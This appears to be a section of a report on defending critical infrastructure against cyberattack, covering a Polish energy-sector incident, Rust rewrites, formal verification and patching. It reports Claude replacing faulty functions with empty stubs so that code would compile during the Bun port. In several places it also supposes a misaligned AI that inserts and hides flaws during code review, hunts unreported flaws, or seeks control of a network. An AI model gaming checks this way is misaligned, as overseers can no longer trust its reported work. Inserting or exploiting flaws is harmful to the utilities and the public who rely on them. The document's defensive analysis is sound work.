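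An attack on a second, smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 people, came to light later. Its staff had first blamed a mistake by maintenance contractors. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the attack to a wind farm. The attackers went from the farm's gateway to its cellular router, and from there into a private APN, a closed mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with remote sites. They found a controller at the heat plant on this network that still had its default password. They explored the plant for a week, then stopped its Siemens controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power.

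This was possible because a misconfiguration in the private network let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that the same setup is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. The finding complicates earlier advice from the FBI and EPA, which on 30 July recommended private APNs as one way to isolate cellular modems. Private APNs do hide controllers from internet scans. But a utility that uses one should have the network block devices from contacting each other and should trust it no more than the internet, as CERT Polska advises when the utility cannot check the network's security.

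### How much would better code have prevented?

Memory-safe or verified code would probably have prevented very little of the campaign in the United States. Unit 42 found that CyberAv3ngers did not need a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) because the controllers were reachable from the internet. Passwords and a gateway would have stopped most of what the FBI and EPA describe. The Minnesota case is less certain because officials there have not said how the attackers got in.

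Better code might have mattered more in Poland. Some of the farms' gateways had previously been vulnerable, sometimes for long periods, to flaws that let an outsider run commands. The attackers may have used such a flaw or a stolen password, but they erased the logs, so CERT Polska could not tell which. It also could not determine how they got into the cellular router. Flawless code might therefore have kept the attackers out, but it would not have changed the factory passwords they found inside. Some of the farms' controllers could check that new software was genuine, but nobody had turned the check on, and a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it.

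These attackers had no reason to look for difficult flaws while easy targets were available. If the exposed controllers were taken off the internet, a misaligned AI that can find unreported flaws could still search for them in other systems, and the gateways in front of the controllers would be an obvious place to look. Disconnecting controllers therefore makes the quality of the gateway's code more important. It also doesn't stop the AI that already schedules the pumps, which needs no route in from the internet.

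## Rewriting vulnerable code in memory-safe languages

The gateway in front of the hilltop tank's controller has to process messages from anyone on the internet, including messages designed to make it malfunction. Much of the code that processes such messages in gateways, routers and operating systems is written in C or C++. These languages let a program read or write almost any memory address, so the programmer has to make sure each address is right. Rewriting the code in a memory-safe language removes most of the errors programmers make in doing this. AI can now do most of the translation, which has made rewriting much cheaper.

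### Two memory errors and how Rust stops them

A buffer is a piece of memory set aside for some data, and a buffer over-read happens when a program reads past its end. Suppose a device can check its connection by sending a server a word and asking for it back:

```
receive word, stated_length      (the word is "pump", the stated length 500)
copy stated_length characters, starting at word, into reply
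send reply
```

The server sends back "pump" and the 496 characters that follow it in memory, which may include a password. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the OpenSSL encryption library, worked this way. *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry) estimates that it affected at least half a million servers and cost at least $500 million to clean up. Writing past the end of a buffer is more dangerous than reading past it, because an attacker may be able to replace the program's data and take control of the program.

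A use-after-free happens when a program gives back a piece of memory and then keeps using it:

```
note = new memory holding "valve 3 open"
free note
secret = new memory holding the engineer's password      (may reuse the same space)
print note                                               (may print the password)
```

Rust, the most widely used memory-safe language for this kind of software, gives every value exactly one owner and frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment, a value can have many read-only references or one that can change it, but not both. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks how long each reference lasts and rejects any that could outlive the value. The second example would not compile because its last line uses `note` after the memory has been freed. The borrowing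 rule also catches a subtler error, in which one part of a program holds a reference to an item in a list while another part lengthens the list and moves it elsewhere in memory.

The compiler rejects ordinary Rust code that copies from a bare address, as C code can, and requires a reference that carries the length of the data. It cannot catch every over-read in advance, because the stated length arrives only when the program runs, so it adds a check to each access. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) explains that when a check fails the program "panics", which normally means that it stops. An attacker who could have taken control of the gateway can then only crash it, which is a large improvement, although a crashed gateway may still cut off a pumping station.

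### What the 70% figure counts

Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that memory errors cause 70% of vulnerabilities. Bradley and Sastry link the figure to a May 2020 post by Alex Gaynor, a software security engineer. The post collects counts that Microsoft, Google and other large software makers published about their own products. Some makers counted every flaw with a public identifier and others counted only the serious ones, but the products were mostly large programs written in C and C++.

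Later writers often drop these qualifications. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) keeps some of them, referring to "up to 70%" of high-severity flaws, while MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) applies the figure to software vulnerabilities in general. In every version, the figure is a share of discovered flaws, so it does not mean that memory safety would prevent 70% of break-ins. The Iranian-affiliated group that tampered with American controllers in 2026 did not need an unknown code flaw.

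The best evidence that changing languages works comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws increased. Together, these figures suggest that other flaws roughly doubled, from about 70 a year to about 150, possibly because researchers looked harder for them.

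Google achieved most of this by writing new code in Rust and leaving much of the old code alone. Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) explains that old code tends to have fewer flaws, so a safer language helps most with new code. This is a good argument against mass rewriting only if the remaining flaws in old code stay hidden. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, note that Claude Mythos Preview, given a one-paragraph prompt, found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Utilities also rely on small libraries that rarely get new code, so using Rust only for new code would barely change them.

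Vander Stoep puts Android's historical rate at about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one, which it fixed before release, for a rate of 0.2 per million. One flaw is a weak basis for a rate, and the Rust code is newer. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, it would still be a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

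### A rewrite from start to finish

Bradley and Sastry propose rewriting code on a much larger scale. Their Great Refactor would be a temporary non-profit organisation that uses AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would target libraries, the shared components programmers use to build other programs. The project would cost about $100 million, most of it from the US government.

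The staff would start with libraries that much other software depends on, that have few maintainers and that have enough tests to check a translation. Dnsmasq, which handles network addresses in many home routers, had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers disclosed memory errors that let attackers run their own code on affected devices. The criteria conflict somewhat, since a project with one maintainer is less likely to have thorough tests.

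Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* explains that older automatic translators convert C to Rust almost literally, which fills the result with unsafe blocks. Code in these marked passages may use raw memory addresses or call C libraries, and the programmer is responsible for doing so correctly because the compiler can't verify it. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports that one tool used for comparison put 97.94% of its generated lines inside unsafe blocks, while its own AI-based translator put in less than 0.1%.

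The largest public effort to improve translation is TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in July 2024. The program aims to match the quality and style of code written by a skilled Rust developer, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page. DARPA funds several competing approaches. Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that one team from four universities received $5 million. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results.

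Intel's TRACTOR tool, IDEAS, translates code into Rust one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that other code depends on. Ordinary software selects the input for an AI model, which writes the Rust. A setting in each file makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks. If a piece fails to compile, the tool prompts the model to try again.

Arvinte and Cornelius tried IDEAS on a version-control program with about 112,000 lines of C, and withheld the program's tests. The translation cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or roughly $2,500 in all. The translated program compiled with no unsafe blocks, but a command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. The model's code compared two memory addresses instead of their contents, and the model had left some file-handling functions as empty stubs. The compiler could not detect the omission because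 stubs are valid code. A developer needed eight hours and $6.50 of further AI use to get the crashing command and a benchmark script working.

**Testing equivalence.** Engineers can give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. On a TRACTOR set of 80 small C projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations passed every test for 73 projects, and for 75 when IDEAS showed the model its test failures as it worked. With the same feedback, GPT-5.4 improved from 63 to 70. AI can also write missing tests. For 68 of the libraries in this set, Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests that exercised an average of 88% of the branches, the points where a program chooses between paths, at about $13 per library. None of these libraries had more than 3,500 lines, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

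A translation must behave identically to the old program on legitimate inputs and reject malicious ones (*Ghosts in the Silicon*, 2026). The server in the first example should still return "pump", but not the 496 characters after it. Engineers who generate tests by recording what the old program does must avoid recording the flaw as correct behaviour. Galois is developing a tool that would prove mathematically that the old and new versions are equivalent.

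The Great Refactor's budget includes 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. If they worked for five years, each would have to check about 1.3 million lines a year, or nearly 6,000 every working day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so AI would have to do most of the reviewing. AI review may catch accidental flaws, but a misaligned AI could deliberately insert flaws and try to hide them.

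**Adoption.** A translation protects nobody until people install it, so Bradley and Sastry budget $10 million for grants to open-source maintainers and five employees to help developers switch. Existing C programs also need to call the new library the way they called the old one, so translators usually add a compatibility layer, which often needs its own unsafe blocks. In 2025, Hamed Okhravi of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and colleagues expected that full adoption of memory-safe systems would probably take decades, but that owners could convert the most important components within about five years. AI has since made rewriting code much faster, but utilities still have to install the new versions.

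### The 2026 Bun port

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how fast a rewrite can now be. Its original language, Zig, leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work cost about $165,000 at list prices and would have taken three engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in presenting the rewrite as a success. But Willison (2026) confirmed that the new version exists by finding 563 Rust file names inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

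Sumner spent three hours with Claude writing rules for the translation and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others, which saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, looked for faults. One reviewer caught a use-after-free bug in which the new code freed memory that a C library was still using. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing faulty functions with stubs, the same shortcut that Intel's translator took. He stopped this by giving the reviewers stricter instructions.

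Bun's tests included more than a million individual checks and were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. All of them passed before Sumner merged the code on 14 May. The rewrite is still known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and the team has fixed them.

On 15 May a programmer reported undefined behaviour in Bun's Rust code. Undefined behaviour occurs when a program breaks one of the language's basic rules and the language no longer guarantees what the program will do. A function stored a reference to some text and used an unsafe block to tell the compiler, wrongly, that the text would last as long as the program. Safe code could therefore read the text after freeing it, an error called use-after-free. wiggels-dev.pages.dev (2026) shows how Miri, a tool that checks Rust code against the memory rules as it runs, detected the error. Bun's developers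 marked the function unsafe and documented what its callers must do, so people now have to check what the compiler could have checked. nlsmdn.vercel.app describes a second report that day and traces both errors to patterns that are sound in Zig but not in Rust.

A week later, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and judged that developers could make about 9,300 of them safe. In July Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, with about 4% of the code inside unsafe blocks. Bun's developers now run Miri on a growing part of the code. According to its documentation, Miri checks only what happens in a particular run, so it cannot prove the rest correct.

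Rust's checks also caught an old error that Claude had copied into the port. The error could write one position past the end of an array. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version had no bounds check to stop this, but the Rust version panicked.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for a rewrite with AI. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says that a repeat would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily on AI. Few volunteer projects have these. At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, rewriting 100 million lines would cost $31 million in AI use, six times what the Great Refactor budgets. At Intel's price it would cost a little over $2 million, but Intel's translation did not work properly at first.

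### Working out the $2 billion saving

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the Great Refactor would save $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited incident costs $4.8 million, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000 and that 70% of flaws are memory-related. The expected cost of one memory flaw is then:

0.5% × $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000

To save $2 billion, the project would have to eliminate about 74,000 such flaws. These make up 70% of all flaws, so the 100 million lines would contain about 106,000 in total, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. The appendix repeats the four assumptions and the $2 billion figure but omits the number of flaws per line, which is needed to calculate the saving.

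The missing number is plausible. At Android's historical rate, there would be 100,000 memory flaws and the saving would be $2.7 billion. Old libraries that many people have inspected may contain fewer flaws, which would reduce the saving. But $4.8 million is far too low for the cost of a flaw in a very popular library, since Heartbleed cost about a hundred times as much.

The 0.5% is the assumption most likely to change, because AI makes exploits cheaper to write. With the other inputs fixed, the saving grows quickly:

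| Share of flaws exploited | Memory flaws exploited | Saving from removing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 370 | $2.0 billion |
| 1% | 740 | $3.8 billion |
| 5% | 3,700 | $18 billion |
| 10% | 7,400 | $36 billion |

The larger figures are probably too high. Attackers need only a few flaws, not thousands, and owners with the same AI tools would find and fix many flaws first. But rewriting clearly becomes more valuable as exploitation gets easier.

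Rewriting is also less likely to be enough if AI attackers can exploit a larger share of flaws. Even a perfect rewrite would leave about 32,000 of the 106,000 flaws, because they are unrelated to memory safety. If AI attackers exploited 10% of those, they would have about 3,200 usable flaws, six times as many as attackers would exploit at today's assumed rate with no rewrite at all. The rewrite would still help a company concerned with the average cost of crime, but a misaligned AI seeking control of one particular network may need only one of the remaining flaws.

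### What a rewrite leaves open

Some of the remaining flaws are memory errors in or beneath unsafe blocks. Momeu and Sen used AI agents to audit 16 widely used Rust packages, many of which wrap C libraries such as OpenSSL, and found 225 bugs that cause undefined behaviour. One was in a package for SSH, a common way of logging in to remote machines. A program with no unsafe code of its own could request the same text from the package twice, and the second request would free the text returned by the first. An attacker can exploit such a bug only if some real program makes the calls in the wrong order. But the median audit cost less than $50, so a misaligned AI could afford many of them. When Momeu and Sen wrote, maintainers had fixed 26 of the 83 findings reported to them.

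Logic errors can survive even in safe Rust. In *A Star is Reborn*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 173 old memory vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind many websites, and found that at least 56 involved errors that safe Rust alone would not prevent. For example, a PHP interpreter translated into Rust might keep its values in numbered slots. If it frees slot 12 but keeps the number, and then stores a database password in that slot, the old number now leads to the password. Every memory access is valid, but the website may show the password to a visitor. Li and colleagues' Rust version handled all 173 cases safely, with an average slowdown of 15%. However, they had to define which values each operation may touch and prove that a core part of the program follows that definition.

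Rewriting a gateway in a memory-safe language does not stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password, and Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to move towards such methods as memory errors become rarer.

Firmware, the software built into a device, is harder to convert. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that code controlling hardware directly cannot be written entirely in safe Rust, and that some simple processors do not support Rust's standard library or even its compiler. Google has nevertheless used Rust in firmware for years. But the owner of a pumping station usually cannot rewrite a PLC's firmware and has to wait for the manufacturer to do it.

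Old versions will remain in use long after safer ones exist. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because owners fear disrupting a stable system. A utility should therefore ask its suppliers which version of each library their devices contain, since a Rust version may exist without being installed in the utility's gateway. Where the new version is installed, repeated crashes may be a sign that someone is testing it for memory errors, but staff could easily dismiss them as ordinary faults. Google found that its Android crash reports did not make clear when a buffer overflow had caused the crash, which slowed its engineers' response.

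## Proving that critical software meets its specification

Formal verification can catch logic errors that would remain even if the gateway in front of the hilltop tank were perfectly rewritten in Rust. An engineer states mathematically what the program must do, then proves that the code does it for every possible input. The method is decades old, but few companies have used it because the proofs took so much skilled labour, much of which AI now does.

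### A breaker that must not close

Suppose a crew is about to repair a power line, and a small controller operates the breaker that connects the line to the grid. An operator marks the line as under repair, and from then on the controller must never close the breaker onto it, since that could kill someone. The controller handles one request at a time:

```
if request = MARK                    then repair := true
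if request = CLEAR                   then repair := false
if request = OPEN                    then open the breaker
if request = CLOSE and not repair    then close the breaker
```

This code is the implementation. The specification is a separate statement of what the code must do or avoid:

for every time t: repair(t) → not close(t)

The arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". Whenever the mark is in place, the controller sends no command to close the breaker.

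Only the last line of code can send that command, and it does so only when `repair` is false. Nothing can change `repair` between the test and the command, because the controller finishes one request before starting the next. This proves that the formula holds for any requests in any order. Testing could not establish this, because even 40 requests of four kinds can arrive in more than a trillion trillion sequences.

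Proofs about real programs have many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them. A program called a proof checker therefore tests each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Because it applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, it could also guard against a dishonest author.

Even with a correct proof, this controller could get the crew killed. If the breaker was already closed when the operator marked the line, the line stays live. The controller never sends a command to close, so the formula holds. The engineer should have written:

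for every time t: repair(t) → open(t)

Here open(t) means that the breaker is open. The code does not satisfy this formula, and an engineer who tried to prove that it does would get stuck and discover why. The fix is to make the controller refuse MARK unless the breaker is open.

The better formula still allows an intruder to send CLEAR and then CLOSE while the crew is working. A controller that never closed the breaker would also satisfy it, so engineers usually add a requirement that valid requests eventually take effect.

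### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the part of an operating system that needs full control of the processor, and one of its jobs is to keep other programs from interfering with each other. When its developers completed the main proof in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, of which they had verified 7,500. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that the proof ran to 200,000 lines and that the whole project, including research and new tools, took about 25 person-years. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) attributes two person-years to designing and writing the kernel, 11 to the proof and nine to the tools. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) uses a total of 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line of code.

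The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract model, the C code and the binary code that the processor runs. It shows that each description can do only what the one before it allows, so security properties of the model also hold for the binary. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that it took about 41 person-months to prove, by way of the model, that the kernel keeps one program's secrets from another, and estimates that proving this directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

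Maintaining and extending a proof also takes a lot of work. By 2025 the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines, most of them written by hand, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025).

CompCert, a verified C compiler, took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that compilers are easier to verify than kernels because their correct behaviour is easy to state: the compiled program must do what the source code describes, while a kernel has many duties that depend on one another. In 2011 researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

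### The HACMS trials

In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, DARPA tested whether proofs would stop skilled attackers. Professional testers first had six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter and its source code, and they took control of it in flight. Engineers then rewrote most of its software and proved that the new version was memory-safe, ignored malformed and unauthenticated messages, and eventually acted on every valid message it received. The testers had another six weeks with all the new source code and could not break in by radio.

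In the next trial, the testers attacked from inside the aircraft's computer, which is closer to the problem of a misaligned AI that a company has itself installed. The trial used the quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. On each aircraft, seL4 divided one computer into two partitions. One held the verified code for communicating with the ground, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program. The testers received administrator rights in the Linux partition.

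After six weeks they had not escaped from that partition or disturbed the operation of either aircraft. One attack, made while the quadcopter was flying, destroyed the camera program but did not affect the flight. In the final phase, the engineers added a verified monitor that kept the helicopter inside a permitted area. Neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware already on a newly delivered camera could make the helicopter leave.

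This is good evidence for partitions, although Fisher and colleagues ran the programme or worked closely with it. The testers could not touch the hardware, which DARPA assumed worked correctly. Six weeks of human effort is also far less than many copies of a current AI model could supply. But extra effort helps only if there is a flaw to find, and an attacker would have to look mainly in what the proofs assumed.

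The trials also showed that owners do not have to verify everything. The engineers left Linux unverified and used the verified kernel to contain it. Fisher and colleagues compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations.

### Proofs written by AI

In early 2026 the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used an AI coding assistant to write 39,000 lines of definitions and proofs about Move, a blockchain programming language with ownership rules like Rust's. He wrote them in 27 working days in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, estimates that the same work would take five to six months without AI, or roughly four to five times as long.

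Other results suggest a larger saving. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 78,277 lines for Isabelle, the checker used for seL4, in 19 active days, or about 4,100 lines a day. If the first seL4 proof took 11 person-years, each person averaged about 80 lines a day. The fifty-fold difference overstates the saving, because the models were translating existing mathematics and produced about ten lines for each line of the original. Proofs about a kernel also require discovering hundreds of facts that nobody has written down.

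AI systems can solve nearly all the problems in at least one benchmark. On Verina, a set of verification problems, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page lists scores of 100% for Aleph and 96.8% for Harmonic's Aristotle. On a separate set of 100 real-world software tasks, Aleph scored 94%, Aristotle 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65%.

A better test is a whole library such as lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Claude wrote and proved most of it between February and April 2026. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude Code sessions, supervised by the Lean developer Kim Morrison. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the project needed further proofs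 about the compression steps.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran removed the theorems and documentation from the code and had another copy of Claude attack it. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash the program's archive reader, which had no proofs written about it.

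The messaging service Signal is a much larger target for verification. In April 2026, Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation launched Signal Shot, a project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code. Software first translates the Rust into Lean. People write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks the proofs (Tegmark, 2026, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*). For example, one function handles numbers so large that it stores each in five pieces. Its specification requires that the input and output leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number p, and that each piece stay within a set size.

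Besides proving many such functions correct, the project has to show that the protocol is secure, that the functions together implement it, and that the code for managing conversations uses it properly. Signal's engineers already had some proofs that run automatically whenever they change the code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that these cover only the core of a new component and that full verification was "still some distance away".

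Microsoft has made more progress on the narrower task of verifying cryptographic code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verified Rust code for two standard algorithms, with AI agents writing proofs. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) quotes one of the engineers as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it".

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, expects AI to draft specifications too, but thinks a person will still have to read each one and confirm that it expresses what was intended. An AI could easily prove the first breaker formula, but somebody who knows how crews work would have to notice that it was the wrong one.

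### Chlipala's argument about unlisted attacks

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that a proof can block kinds of attack that its author never thought of. This would be very valuable against an AI that finds flaws no human has imagined. The argument is a proof by contradiction, and it works for the breaker controller as follows:

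1. The specification forbids something that the controller is physically able to do, which is to close the breaker while the repair mark is in place.
2. Suppose that a cleverly constructed message would let an attacker run any code on the controller.
3. The attacker could then use that code to close the breaker while the mark is in place.
4. The proof covers every possible message and shows that none of them leads to this, so no such message exists.

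An engineer who proves that software meets its specification does not need to know whether an attack would use a buffer overflow or a technique nobody has invented yet. Even a weak specification is enough to rule out an attacker who can run any code. Chlipala gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that requires only a positive output. Such an attacker could make the service return zero, which would violate the specification, so a proof that the service meets it shows that no attacker can have that much control.

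The argument is sound, but it rules out only attackers who can make the program do anything they like. Someone might still be able to make the adding service return a wrong positive number. An intruder could cause a blackout by opening every breaker in a region without violating either breaker formula. Chlipala acknowledges that engineers writing a specification sometimes overlook a whole aspect, such as whether secrets leak through timing.

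### Testing the argument against the trusted base

The fourth step also depends on the trusted base, meaning the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold. An attack that exploits a flaw in the trusted base can succeed even if the proof is correct.

Specifications and proofs can also contain errors. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 flaws in two cryptographic libraries whose developer had advertised their verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal's new encryption. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant in a formula. Publishing a clear list of what the proofs cover would have helped users with the first nine flaws but not the other four.

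Hardware can fail in ways that the proof assumes cannot happen. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of a memory chip so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changes bits in a neighbouring row. If that changed the breaker's repair mark, the controller would carry out the next CLOSE request and electrify the line. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the kernel's guarantees do not apply if faulty hardware or a cosmic ray alters memory. They also depend on devices such as network cards not overwriting the kernel through direct memory access, which bypasses the processor.

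Timing leaks are another gap. A program may take slightly longer when one digit of a secret key is a 1, and an attacker who measures enough responses may be able to work out the key. The attacker could then send requests that look genuine. The seL4 confidentiality proof does not cover such leaks, and the breaker proof would not either. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on proofs about timing and about processors with several cores. The work on several cores matters here because one core might test `repair` just before another sets it.

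Even a key that never leaks protects the controller only if the cryptography is sound. The HACMS engineers proved that the quadcopter ignored messages without valid credentials, but their proof could not show that credentials are mathematically difficult to forge. Engineers have to assume they are, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

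Administrators' settings are probably the easiest part of the trusted base to attack. Klein and colleagues assume that someone has configured the system according to the intended access policy. They developed a tool that sets up the partitions from a written description and proved the tool's design correct, but it cannot check whether the description is a good one. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) gives recent examples of break-ins where the code worked as written, including one through an outside AI tool with too much access. In Poland in 2025, the attackers had administrator rights on the devices that separated network segments, so even verified firewalls would have carried out their commands.

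Proof checkers have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed Lean accepting a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. Anthropic's genuine proof took 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since written a fix. Engineers can reduce the risk by running important proofs through a second, independently written checker.

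The proof could still pass despite any of these failures, so the owner of the breaker needs another way to notice them. A separate voltage sensor on the line could raise an alarm if the line is live while the repair mark is in place. The sensor should not share a processor or password with the controller.

### What to verify now

Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States*, propose using formal methods for the software of US companies where a cyber incident could cause a regional or national catastrophe. That is a sensible long-term aim, but far too much code to start with. The National Academies observe that successful projects have mostly concerned code that is critical, heavily used and fairly small. It also helps if the code seldom changes, because each change may require new proofs. Several components of a utility's equipment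 meet these conditions:

| Component | What engineers would prove | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Message parser in a gateway | It handles every message as the format requires | EverParse, used in Microsoft's Hyper-V |
| Cryptographic code in a VPN | It computes exactly what the standard requires | Project Everest's code, used in the WireGuard VPN |
| Kernel of a gateway or controller | A program in one partition cannot alter another | seL4 |
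| Interlock on a breaker or pump | It never sends a dangerous command in stated conditions | The monitor on the HACMS helicopter |

Engineers can verify larger programs if they design them for proof. The iFACTS system for British air traffic controllers has 250,000 lines of code. Its developers proved that the code does not crash and that some of what it computes is correct. They worked on it from 2006 to 2011, using a restricted programming language that made proofs easier. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, since engineers first have to work out what it was supposed to do. That advice rules out verifying most SCADA servers and the full versions of Windows and Linux that they run on.

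The AI that schedules the pumps cannot be proven to meet its specification either, because, as Chlipala notes, nobody can prove in advance that a learned component will not behave unexpectedly. Proofs about physical equipment are also harder than proofs about software alone, because they need a mathematical model of how the water or electricity behaves.

For the hilltop tank, the gateway is the best place to begin. Its manufacturer could run it on seL4, with a verified message parser and verified cryptography in one partition and the ordinary Linux web page for administrators in another. An attacker who took over the web page could not use it to reach the pump, as long as the trusted base worked as assumed and the settings didn't allow the page to send commands. The old controller behind the gateway could stay as it was.

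The specification could also forbid the gateway from forwarding any set point above the tank's safe level, even one sent from a stolen login or by the AI scheduler. The AI could still let the tank run dry unless the engineers had also thought to set a lower limit.

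## Finding and patching flaws before they are exploited

Most of the software at the company with the hilltop tank will stay unproven for years, and much of it will still be written in C. The company therefore relies on someone finding and fixing each flaw before an attacker uses it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but checking the findings, releasing fixes and installing them still takes weeks in an office and can take more than a year in a plant.

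### One flaw from discovery to installation

In 2026 Claude found a flaw in open62541, a free library that industrial machines can use to exchange data. Anthropic (2026) lists the flaw as high severity. A message can carry a table of values with the table's dimensions, which the library multiplies to check the size. If the dimensions are huge, the product is too big to store and wraps round to a wrong number, and the library may then write to the wrong part of memory.

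A fix for a flaw like this reaches a pumping station in six steps:

1. A researcher or an AI model suspects a mistake and builds a test input that triggers it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the library's maintainers. By convention, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
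3. The maintainers write a fix. This takes two weeks on average for serious flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
4. The maintainers release a new version of the library. Each manufacturer that uses it then has to build it into its own firmware and release that.
5. The utility tests the firmware on a spare device. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that infrastructure operators often struggle with this because their equipment is so customised.
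6. Staff install the firmware and read the version number back from the device, since a work order marked "done" does not prove that the new version is running.

Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. An owner who installs the fix late may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

The best figures for offices come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which draws on more than a billion patching records. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws on CISA's list of those already exploited, up from 32 days a year earlier. They fully patched only 26% of these flaws, so the median presumably covers only that 26%.

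Cloud providers can patch their own machines much faster, because they can move customers' work elsewhere while they restart one. They publish few figures, but an urgent fix usually takes hours or days. Customers still have to patch the software they run on rented machines.

A plant often has no other equipment that can take over during an update. Updating a boiler or turbine controller usually means restarting it, which stops the process, and a large unit can take many hours to cool down and start again safely. Staff may then have to repeat the safety tests. Engineers therefore save updates for a planned shutdown, which many plants hold once a year or less. A pumping station with two pumps can keep running, since staff can update one controller while the other pump fills the tank.

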